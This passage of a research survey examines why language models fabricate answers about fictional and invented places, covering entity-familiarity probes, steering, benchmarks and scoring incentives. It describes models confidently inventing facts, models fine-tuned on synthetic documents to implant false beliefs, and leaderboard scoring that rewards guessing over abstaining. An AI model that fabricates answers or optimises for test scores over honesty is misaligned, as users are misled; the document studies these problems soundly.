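| High but natural value, last token of the name only | +1.5 |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the drop from 46 to 12 points presumably comes from editing fewer tokens, so the relevant comparison for naturalness is between 12 and 1.5.

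Che and Li also swapped values between 148 matched pairs of questions, each with one known and one unknown name. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the questions with unknown names. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from the unknown question into the known one reproduced only 12% of that difference, and copying it the other way removed only 7%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

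Whether a name is familiar still affects the model's answers. In another test, researchers referred to the same thing by either a common name or a rare alias, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* or "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying all the activations at one position from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered nearly the whole gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. So the activations at that position carried the information about familiarity, but most of it was outside the feature that researchers had named after it.

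A broader measure, the average difference between a model's activations for known and unknown names, worked better. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known name the value from an unknown one reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. The reverse swap removed only 7%, possibly because other parts of Llama carry the same information and make up for the change. In Gemma 2 2B, the first swap reproduced 27% of the difference and the reverse removed 61%. The two models therefore seem to handle unfamiliar names differently, so Haiku's mechanism may not be universal.

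### Detecting a made-up name without declining

A model can also represent a name as unfamiliar and still make up an answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places and things, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From the fifth layer onwards, a probe separated the invented names from real ones perfectly, yet the model fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

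Steering the model along two directions that separated real names from fake ones had opposite effects on fabrication. One direction, taken from the difference in activations, made fabrication more common. The other, based on the words that tend to begin cautious and confident answers, reduced it from about 70% to 40%. Combining this second direction with one that promotes refusals worked better. The model then declined 73% of questions about obviously invented names such as Karvistan and 60% of those about plausible inventions such as the Treaty of Valmora, while wrongly declining 1.8% of questions about real things.

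The detectors' perfect accuracy may be partly due to odd spelling. The size of a name's input representation, before the first layer processes it, was enough to classify 83% of the names correctly. Galeone and colleagues reply that their detectors also distinguished obscure real names from common ones, which spelling alone wouldn't explain as easily.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, reduced this problem by making invented Polish names about as long in tokens as real ones. Brzezinka tested twelve newer models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 1,440 names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, 240 of them invented. Probes could separate real from invented names in all four model families. In the models that developers had trained heavily on Polish text, the probe's score also rose with the number of Wikipedia page views a real name received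 (correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). This correlation was much weaker in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models (at most 0.11). Familiarity is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the training data as well as the size of the model.

Only one of the twelve models, Gemma 4 12B, declined questions unprompted. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers, and judges rated only 16% of its answers correct even for the most popular tenth of names. A detectable difference between real and invented names evidently isn't enough to make a model abstain, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning determines how a model responds to unfamiliar questions.

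In Gemma 4 12B, steering away from familiarity raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering towards it lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. This extends the steering result to a newer and larger model, but it shows only that the direction can control refusals. It doesn't show whether the model relies on that direction without steering, the question Che and Li raised about the smaller Gemma. They also cite a 2026 replication by Vicentino on a Qwen model, in which steering a single feature didn't improve calibration and removing several features increased hallucination.

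### Predicting a wrong answer

A model can recognise a name without being able to answer a question about it, as the Karpathy case shows, so some researchers train probes to predict whether the answer will be right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues tracked how well this works at different points in an answer. The probes predict well just after the prompt, before the model has written anything, which suggests that the activations reflect how likely the model is to answer correctly. They get worse as the model writes, but are most accurate at the words that contain the answer. In an example from *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a model writes that the capital of South Carolina is "Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education". The word "Columbia" would be the best place to check for an error.

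Ferrando and colleagues found a weaker signal in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters before it answered. In randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one right answer, one feature was more active before the wrong answer about 73% of the time. The same feature is active on news reports that say the cause of a fire is still under investigation or that someone's condition hasn't been disclosed, so it seems to track missing information in general.

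These correlations could help a developer build a warning system, but they don't show that the model uses the signal when it writes. The signal also differs from familiarity. According to Brzezinka, a measurement in an earlier study of the Polish Bielik models could separate well-known from invented names almost perfectly before the answer, but it was much less informative about whether the answer would be correct. In the newer study, methods that examined the finished answer predicted errors better on average than those that examined only the question.

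### True, false, fictional and coined statements

None of the experiments on name recognition compared famous fictional places with newly coined ones. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, did include both, although they measured how stable a model's judgements of truth are, not how often it invents facts. Their statements about cities were of four kinds:

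- true ("The city of Surat is located in India")
- false (Palembang is in the Dominican Republic)
- fictional (Bikini Bottom, from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, is in the Pacific Ocean)
- coined (Norminsk is in Jamoates)

In tests of 21 open models, the researchers asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. They then asked again with 100 fictional or coined statements in front of the question, and measured

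retraction rate = true statements no longer accepted ÷ true statements accepted at first

| Statements placed before the question | Median retraction rate for cities |
| --- | --- |
| Coined, with spelling patterned on real names | 51% |
| Coined, with spelling patterned on fictional names | 53% |
| Fictional | 27% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% |

Coined statements disrupted the models' judgements of real geography much more than fictional statements did. Spelling probably isn't the reason, since one set of coined names imitated the letter patterns of the fictional names. But 100 nonsensical sentences at the start of a prompt may also suggest that the next sentence is nonsense, which would make a model reject true statements without any change in what it has stored about Surat.

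The researchers repeated the test by training a probe to recognise true statements, then retraining it with fictional or coined statements labelled as true. For cities, fewer than 2% of the true statements that the first probe accepted were no longer accepted after retraining. This is much lower than the rates in the table, but retraining a probe changes only the researchers' classifier, while adding text to the prompt changes the model's computation. Whether fictional or coined statements had the larger effect with probes also varied between subjects.

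Models also gave higher probabilities to the words in fictional statements than to the words in coined statements, as expected if fictional places appear in the training data. On average, though, false statements about real things were more probable than either, so a statement's familiarity is a poor guide to its truth.

### Two possible routes to a false answer about a place

Together, these experiments suggest that models may go wrong about famous fictional countries and newly invented ones for different reasons, though none of them tests this directly.

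Wakanda would probably count as a known name. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model could recall facts about it, and a model can recall Wakanda's capital, ruler and main mineral even though the country doesn't exist. If other models work like Haiku, recognising the name would suppress the default refusal. The model would then answer, and whether it mentioned that Wakanda is fictional would depend on other information, including how the user phrased the question. A question about Wakanda's fishing treaty with Portugal would resemble the one about Karpathy's papers, because the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing.

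A coined name such as Norlandia shouldn't suppress the refusal. The model would still fabricate an answer if its refusal was too weak to overcome the usual pattern of completing "The capital of Norlandia is" with a city. Haiku's refusal overcame this kind of pattern when it was asked about Michael Batkin, but Gemma 2 2B apparently followed a similar pattern in most of its answers about invented things. A name that closely resembles a real one might fall between familiar and unfamiliar, though "Michael Joordan" suggests that a single extra letter can make a name unfamiliar.

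To test the hypothesis, researchers could ask a model the same questions about Wakanda, Norlandia and Zambia, compare the activations, and swap them between prompts at their natural values. If the hypothesis is right, making Norlandia look familiar should produce more invented answers, and making Wakanda look unfamiliar should produce more answers like "I don't know that country". Those answers would avoid inventions but wouldn't tell the user that Wakanda is fictional. To do that, the model would have to use what it has stored about the comics.

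## What models say about fictional and non-existent places

Nobody seems to have published a transcript in which a language model presents Wakanda as a real country. The closest published examples are answers about made-up names such as Norlandia, and exchanges that researchers wrote themselves, such as the one about Freedonia in the paper by Liu and colleagues. We therefore have to predict how a model would handle Wakanda from experiments with other false or invented material. We also have to specify the question, because both the right answer and the likely mistake depend on it.

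### Four questions

Within the fiction, the capital of Wakanda is Birnin Zana. Fan sites, film reviews and encyclopedias give the name, often near words like "Marvel" or "fictional". A good answer to "What is the capital of Wakanda?" names the city and adds that the country is fictional, unless the conversation is obviously about the films. The most likely bad answer gives the right city without saying that the country is fictional, for example in a list of African capitals. People who write "The capital of X is Y" almost never add whether X exists, and fine-tuning on short answers would teach a model to give only the name.

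The question "What was Wakanda's GDP last year?" has no answer. The stories describe a very rich country but don't give annual GDP figures. The training text contains thousands of sentences giving the GDP of real countries, and perhaps a few playful estimates for Wakanda. A good answer explains that no figure exists because the country is fictional. A model that gives a figure like "$1.2 trillion" is making the kind of blind guess that Kang and colleagues produced in their fine-tuning experiments. "I don't know" would be a milder error, but it would still misleadingly suggest that a figure exists.

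If a British tourist asks what visa they need for Wakanda, the question has a false premise, which a good answer corrects by saying that Wakanda is fictional. Government travel pages describe visa rules for real countries in nearly identical wording, while the Wakanda stories mostly describe a kingdom that hides from outsiders. A model answers badly if the common pattern for visa questions outweighs the word "Wakanda", as in the overshadowing experiments.

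When a user asks "What is the capital of Norlandia?", the model's training text contains only similar names. The model should say that it doesn't recognise the country, and perhaps ask where the user came across it. Saying that Norlandia doesn't exist would go slightly too far, since the name could come from an unpublished novel or the user's own game. If the model's default refusal is too weak, it invents a city instead.

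Only the Norlandia example is purely a case of missing data. The bad answers about Wakanda all leave out the fact that a statement comes from a story.

### Wakanda as a trade partner

Fiction sometimes appears online without being labelled as fiction. In December 2019, Francis Tseng, a research fellow at the Jain Family Institute, found Wakanda listed as a US free-trade partner on the Department of Agriculture's Tariff Tracker website. Snopes' *Did the US List Fictional Wakanda as a Trading Partner?* (2019) traces the story to his tweet. Before the department removed the entry, Tseng downloaded a spreadsheet of tariff codes for goods traded with Wakanda, including live animals, dairy products, tobacco and alcohol. He told Reuters, in a report carried by IOL, that he first thought he had misremembered the name of the country in the film *Black Panther*.

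A spokesman said staff had been using test files to check the system for a few weeks and should have removed the Wakanda data afterwards, according to The Hill's *Black Panther’s fictional home Wakanda was listed on USDA tariff tracker*. The listing was real, but it was left over from testing and didn't mean officials thought Wakanda existed. The episode also had nothing to do with AI, as it happened almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

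The spreadsheet shows how a factual format can remove every sign that something is fictional. If a model's training data included it, the rows for Wakanda would look like the rows for a real country. But the listing probably made later models more likely to treat Wakanda as fictional, because the spreadsheet was online only briefly, while many news sites published articles that call Wakanda fictional in the headline. A chatbot that searched the web and found only the spreadsheet would be more likely to answer wrongly, because it would have an official source for a false claim.

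### Do labels prevent a model from learning fiction as fact?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when they train a model on invented documents. They chose 24 false claims, including one that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is closer to 350°F). For each claim, they had a language model describe a world where the claim was true and write documents from that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, usually on one claim at a time, using 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

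The models also used the claims in tasks that didn't mention them. One set of documents credited a made-up researcher, Elena Marconi, with discovering that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked the model trained on these documents to improve a trading program, it cited Marconi's work as the basis for its changes. The models also stood by most of the implanted claims in a debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. The exceptions were mainly claims that conflict with basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

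These documents presented their claims as true. To test whether a warning would help, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another version also listed the false points, and a third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened the model's belief in claims that conflict with basic knowledge but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. The model understood the notices, since it easily recognised that the documents were false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy.

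Labeling documents as fiction seems to work no better. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned models on documents with notices before and after the text marking it as fictional. The models later identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

The training loss suggests a reason. A model could learn to predict the claim that cakes bake at 450°F only in documents that start with a warning, but it can lower its loss just as well by making the claim more probable everywhere. Nothing in the labelled documents penalises this, so the model may repeat the claim when a user asks about cakes without the warning.

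Some framings are better at keeping a model from learning false claims as fact. gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, reported informal experiments in which a plain statement that a document was false had little effect, but the model learned the document's claims less strongly when the text named a well-known fiction author as its source. gabeorosan guesses that models respond better to framings that resemble those in their original training text. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations in which the instructions said that certain claims were false and told the model to act as if they were true. Once the researchers removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

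Penman's own solution changes the training step. He trains a small add-on module once, and it then alters how each document changes the model during fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned this way on the same documents, without any labels, called the claims fictional about 91% of the time. If other researchers can reproduce this result, the method would be much more dependable than labelling, though someone has to decide beforehand which documents are fiction.

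All these researchers fine-tuned finished models on a concentrated dose of false text. Pretraining on ordinary text should make it easier for a model to learn that Wakanda is fictional, because many separate sentences state this, rather than a single notice at the top of a page. The name also often appears near those of actors, comics and films. A claim that Wakanda exists would contradict a lot of what the model has learned, much like the claim about gravity, whereas nothing in the training text contradicts a false document about Norlandia.

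One experiment measured this kind of knowledge directly. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave models the text "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and recorded the probability of "real" compared with "fictional". They repeated this for other famous inventions, for coined names such as the Ondari River, and for real things. Their score was

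separation = average probability of "real" for 24 real things − the same average for 24 fictional things

which is 1 if the model distinguishes them perfectly and 0 if it can't distinguish them at all. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on invented documents about a single false fact damaged its ability to tell real things from coined ones. Another version learned from documents about roughly a thousand false facts, each with its fact stated in the prompt, and it kept most of that ability. It continued to separate real things from famous fiction as well as from coined names. A model can therefore absorb many false documents without generally confusing fiction with reality, at least when the prompt tells it which false fact each document assumes.

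### Tests with coined names

Sutradhar and Roger asked the models directly whether something was real. Users rarely do that, and other researchers have tested how models respond to questions that assume an invented thing exists.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made up names in two ways for *HalluLens*. They created 8,000 names, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked that the results weren't in the original databases. They also had three language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and removed any name they found in a web search. Each test question asked about one of these names, in one of ten wordings.

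Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, then judged whether each answer treated the thing as real. It agreed with human judges 95% of the time. The table gives results for six of the 13 models, along with how often the same models declined short questions that Wikipedia can answer:

| Model | Treated a recombined species or medicine name as real | Treated an invented business, event or product as real | Declined an answerable question |
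| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

The best scores look less impressive in light of the last column. Llama 3.1 8B rarely made things up about invented names, but it also declined five out of six questions that it should have been able to answer. A tendency to decline questions doesn't explain the results alone, though, because Claude 3 Sonnet declined more than half of the answerable questions and still accepted most of the recombined names. The Gemma models declined every question about an invented medicine because they decline questions about medicines in general, so those results don't show whether they can recognize an invented one.

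Some answers are also hard to grade. One Claude model described *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a plant that doesn't exist, as a flowering plant native to Mexico, and then said it couldn't confidently provide more. A user would learn that the model was unsure of the details, but not that the plant was made up.

HalluLens would not detect the main error to worry about with Wakanda, for much the same reason that the theorems about pretraining would not. Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it, and the comics support many statements about Wakanda. Made-up names avoid this problem because the training data support no statements about them, but for the same reason, testing models on those names reveals little about how they handle famous fiction.

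### Asking whether something exists, or assuming that it does

A larger test, *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), shows how much the wording matters. The researchers generated 62,411 names by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and other names included "Battle for Wagner" and "Dock Hill miners' strike". The researchers kept only names that never appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. A model is therefore unlikely to have learned about the things named, though some may exist, especially as the collection ends in 2023.

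They then asked some questions that left the matter open, such as "Does X exist?", and others that assumed that X was real. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each answer abstained. These are the shares of answers about invented events, creative works and places that did not:

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means or refers to | Asked where it was or took place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
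| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.0% | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.3% | 33.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 80.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9% | 57.7% | 67.5% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, shows the effect most clearly. It almost always answered suitably when asked whether invented things existed, but when asked where they were, it described a location for four out of five of them at the low reasoning setting. So it had some way of telling that the names were suspect, but whether this affected its answer depended on how the question was worded. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception in the table, but it showed the usual pattern with invented technical terms. Its rate for those rose from 2.8% to 35% when the question asked what the term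 meant.

If the same applies to famous fiction, a model that correctly answers "Is Wakanda real?" might still give advice on getting a visa for Wakanda. Asking whether a place is real would then be a poor test of whether a model is safe to use for geography homework.

Larger models weren't reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of made-up locations fell from 33% in the smallest model to 16% in the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 43% in the 32-billion one. In Llama 3, it rose from 4% at 8 billion parameters to 36% at 70 billion. As in HalluLens, this is partly because the small Llama model often abstained, even on common real things.

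Abstaining also didn't guarantee an accurate answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers in which models abstained and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about something related. Eleven of those 23 contained errors or further inventions. For example, a model might say it doesn't recognize Norlandia and then suggest that the user might mean the "Duchy of Norland".

These tests are limited evidence about invented countries. Nobody has a complete list of battles, bookshops or plants, so a model can't easily rule one out. There are only about 200 countries, and a good model has learned them all, so it has much better reason to doubt a new one. Even so, Gemma 2 2B often fabricated answers about Norlandia and similar inventions. *PhantomBench* also tested no models newer than 2025, and it tested them without web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain,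 probably because they find no results for the name. That should help with Norlandia, but a search for Wakanda returns millions of pages.

### How one invented sentence leads to the next

Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so an early choice can shape the rest of the answer. The following example traces an answer to "What visa does a British tourist need for Wakanda?" The probabilities are invented for illustration. The last column gives the chance, across all possible continuations, that the finished answer will include the fact that Wakanda is fictional.

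| Token added to the answer | Its probability | Chance that the finished answer calls Wakanda fictional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | – | 60% |
| British | 30% | 15% |
| tourists | 90% | 14% |
| need | 60% | 6% |
| a | 70% | 3% |
| 30-day | 40% | 2% |
| visa | 95% | 2% |

Suppose the model starts with a 60% chance of correcting the user. Its most probable first token is "Wakanda", at 50%, which nearly always leads to "Wakanda is a fictional country". The program happens to draw "British" instead. Most answers that begin with that word are ordinary visa advice, so the chance of a correction drops to 15% before the model has made any claim. Once the answer contains a visa rule, the model could correct the user only by contradicting the sentence it is writing.

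A program that always picked the most probable token would have avoided this error. But if the probabilities of "Wakanda" and "British" were swapped, the same program would pick the wrong token every time and continue from it.

The model's next sentence continues from the visa rule. In the training text, pages that state a visa rule usually go on to give the fee, the documents required and how long a passport must remain valid, and they almost never add that the country is imaginary. The model may therefore produce all of these details for Wakanda. It may also include details from the original fiction, such as the name Birnin Zana, which would make the invented parts more convincing. Sutradhar and Roger print two answers that build up in this way. A model started from a false fact in its prompt, made up authorities to support it and dismissed the true account as outdated.

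In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues showed that a model can make false claims that it can recognise as false. They used questions that take several steps to work out but invite an immediate yes or no. When they asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number, it answered no and claimed as justification that 9,677 equals 13 × 745. But 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. Asked separately whether 9,677 is divisible by 13, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Overall, when shown their own mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 identified 87%.

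The false multiplication therefore arose mainly because GPT-4 had already answered "no", and a factorisation usually follows that answer, rather than because the model lacked the ability to get it right. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering improved their accuracy, but some errors remained.

### Do errors compound with length?

Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, makes a more general argument against models that write one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer away from every correct answer, and that the answer can't return. If the tokens are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

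(1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is 0.1%, the chance that an answer has no errors is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and 0.7% for 5,000. According to the argument, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain errors, however small e is.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. The risk of error varies from token to token. In the visa example, the first word mattered a great deal, while "visa" was almost certain to follow "30-day". Many tokens only complete a word or a stock phrase, so a long answer may have few points where it can go wrong.

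Errors within an answer aren't independent, as snowballing shows. Two models that write ten-claim answers could both get one claim in ten wrong on average. If the first model's errors are independent, only 35% of its answers are free of errors (0.9¹⁰). If the second model's errors always come together, so that one answer in ten is entirely false and the rest are entirely true, 90% are free of errors. Snowballing makes a bad answer much worse, but for the same total number of false claims, it leaves more answers free of errors.

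A weaker version of the argument still holds. Longer answers contain more claims and so more chances to be wrong. When GPT-4o wrote long answers to questions based on Wikipedia articles, Bang and colleagues found support in Wikipedia for 71% of its claims. But anyone who writes at length has this problem, so it has little to do with writing one token at a time in particular.

For current models, the most important assumption is that a model can't correct a mistake partway through an answer. A model can write "Actually, Wakanda is a fictional country" after giving the visa rule. Reasoning models can also fix a mistake in their reasoning before the user reads anything.

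### Do reasoning models correct themselves?

Models don't reliably reject false claims they have been trained to believe, even when told to question them. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to think critically about whether its knowledge was reliable. They varied how long it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it mostly repeated itself. Longer reasoning barely reduced how often it gave the false answer. The model switched between the true and false versions while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and with the more plausible claims it usually switched from true to false. In one case it noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but then decided on 450°F.

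This is a harsh test because the researchers had trained the model on thousands of documents that supported the false claim. Reasoning often helps when a model has stored the right fact and nothing has overwritten it, as in the tests of recall for Wikipedia facts.

The results for coined names are mixed. In *PhantomBench*, reasoning models made things up more often than most other models when a question assumed that the thing existed, but they also differ from those models in many ways besides reasoning. When Jung and Gonen changed only the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS, from low to medium, it made things up less often. That comparison is also imperfect, because the model often ran out of space at the medium setting and they could count only the answers it finished.

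Reasoning should therefore help more with Wakanda than with Norlandia. If a model writes a sentence about Wakanda before answering the visa question, it has a good chance of writing "fictional country", and the rest of its answer will build on those words. It has no such sentence to recall about Norlandia, however long it reasons.

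## Why guessing survives later training

Developers can train a model to abstain. In Kang and colleagues' relabelling experiments, a small model learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But assistants still guess, and there are two main explanations. One is that popular tests give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. The other is that post-training rewards favour confident answers directly, partly because human raters dislike hedging.

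### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of its answer expects 0.3 points if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under such scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes. The proof assumes only that every question has some answer that earns the point, which means at least one possible answer has a chance of being right.

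Now suppose that each wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points from answering. With a penalty of 3, the model that is 30% sure expects 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it should abstain. In general, answering is worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L)

If we call this threshold t, the penalty that produces it is L = t/(1 − t).

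| Threshold (t) | Penalty (L) | Expected score if 30% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, which is a misprint.)

A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

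Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering entrance exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want AI tests to state the penalty in the instructions, as these exams do. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model does best when the penalty is high, and a model that guesses does best when it is zero. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well in both cases by adjusting how often it abstains.

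Right-or-wrong scoring also fails to reward a model for saying that a place is fictional. If a trivia test asks for the capital of Wakanda and the answer key lists "Birnin Zana", a model gets full marks for the name alone.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this scoring is in ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine of them marked each answer, or each part of an answer, as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real software. On SWE-bench, a broken fix gets the same score as the response "I can't find the fault".

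The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. But Kalai and colleagues point out that the grader is instructed to give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user solve the problem. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. Some tests reward abstention. HELM, one of the leaderboards, has a separate safety section with a social bias test where "I don't know" is often the correct answer. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts a point for each error. But a company that wants to advertise a more capable model usually reports accuracy.

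SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on it:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points more accurate but makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

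When Kalai's group repeated the comparison for the Nature paper, the newer model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The researchers then told both models that there was no penalty and that they should always make their best guess. The newer model almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Only about 9% of its extra answers were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

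### Four models under different scoring rules

The main experiment in the Nature paper tests whether a developer who looks only at test scores would adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, at default settings. They added a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system outputs the first one, and otherwise it outputs "I don't know". The check works because invented answers tend to vary, as with Kalai's three birthdays.

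In one condition, the questions didn't mention scoring, and the researchers simply calculated what the answers would earn with and without a penalty. In the other, each question stated how much credit an abstention would earn, which is equivalent to stating a penalty. The table gives average scores per question, first without the check and then with it:

| Model | Scoring unstated, no penalty | Scoring unstated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
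| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check. But the check also lowers the share of wrong answers (the first column minus the second), from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude.

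When the questions stated the scoring, the check raised every model's score, with or without a penalty. But abstaining made no sense without a penalty, so the researchers changed the check for that version to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains in the third column come from that choice between answers, so they don't show that abstaining more can improve plain accuracy. The researchers want to encourage systems that are given the scoring to choose the right technique for it.

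Stating a penalty of 1 helped even without the check. For example, it raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But the models still didn't abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always output "I don't know" would have scored higher.

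Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers in real conversations. The right penalty also depends on the question, since a made-up meaning for PGGB does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A model that correctly abstains when the prompt includes a penalty may still guess when a pupil asks about Wakanda's mines without stating one.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

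Post-training can make a model's estimates of its own uncertainty less accurate, and the model needs those estimates to abstain at the right times. The best-known example is GPT-4 (2023). Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate less closely after reinforcement learning than before.

Reinforcement learning changed the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers without much effect on how often it was right. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the model after reinforcement learning averaged 74.0%. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others.

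Rewarding correct answers can have this effect. Suppose a calibrated model gives four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If it samples its answer from these, it will be right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of the time. If it always chooses the first option, it will be right 40%. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of the first option towards 100%, although that option is still right only 40% of the time. GPT-4's training used human preferences rather than a simple reward for correct answers, so this may be only part of the explanation.

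The base model's calibration remains useful. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a pretrained model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version without retraining either. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) treats changes in confidence as a general effect of preference training, so the problem isn't limited to GPT-4.

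Worse calibration doesn't by itself mean more hallucination. The pretraining bound implies that a model that rarely makes things up must be badly calibrated as a model of text, because abstentions are more common in its output than in its training text. The GPT-4 result shows only that the probability the model assigned to an answer was a less reliable guide to whether the answer was right after post-training than before.

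### Leaderboards or raters?

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data, model designs and training methods. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they didn't train any models. In OpenAI's summary of the preprint, they concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A leaderboard affects a model only through the people who decide how to train it and which version to release.

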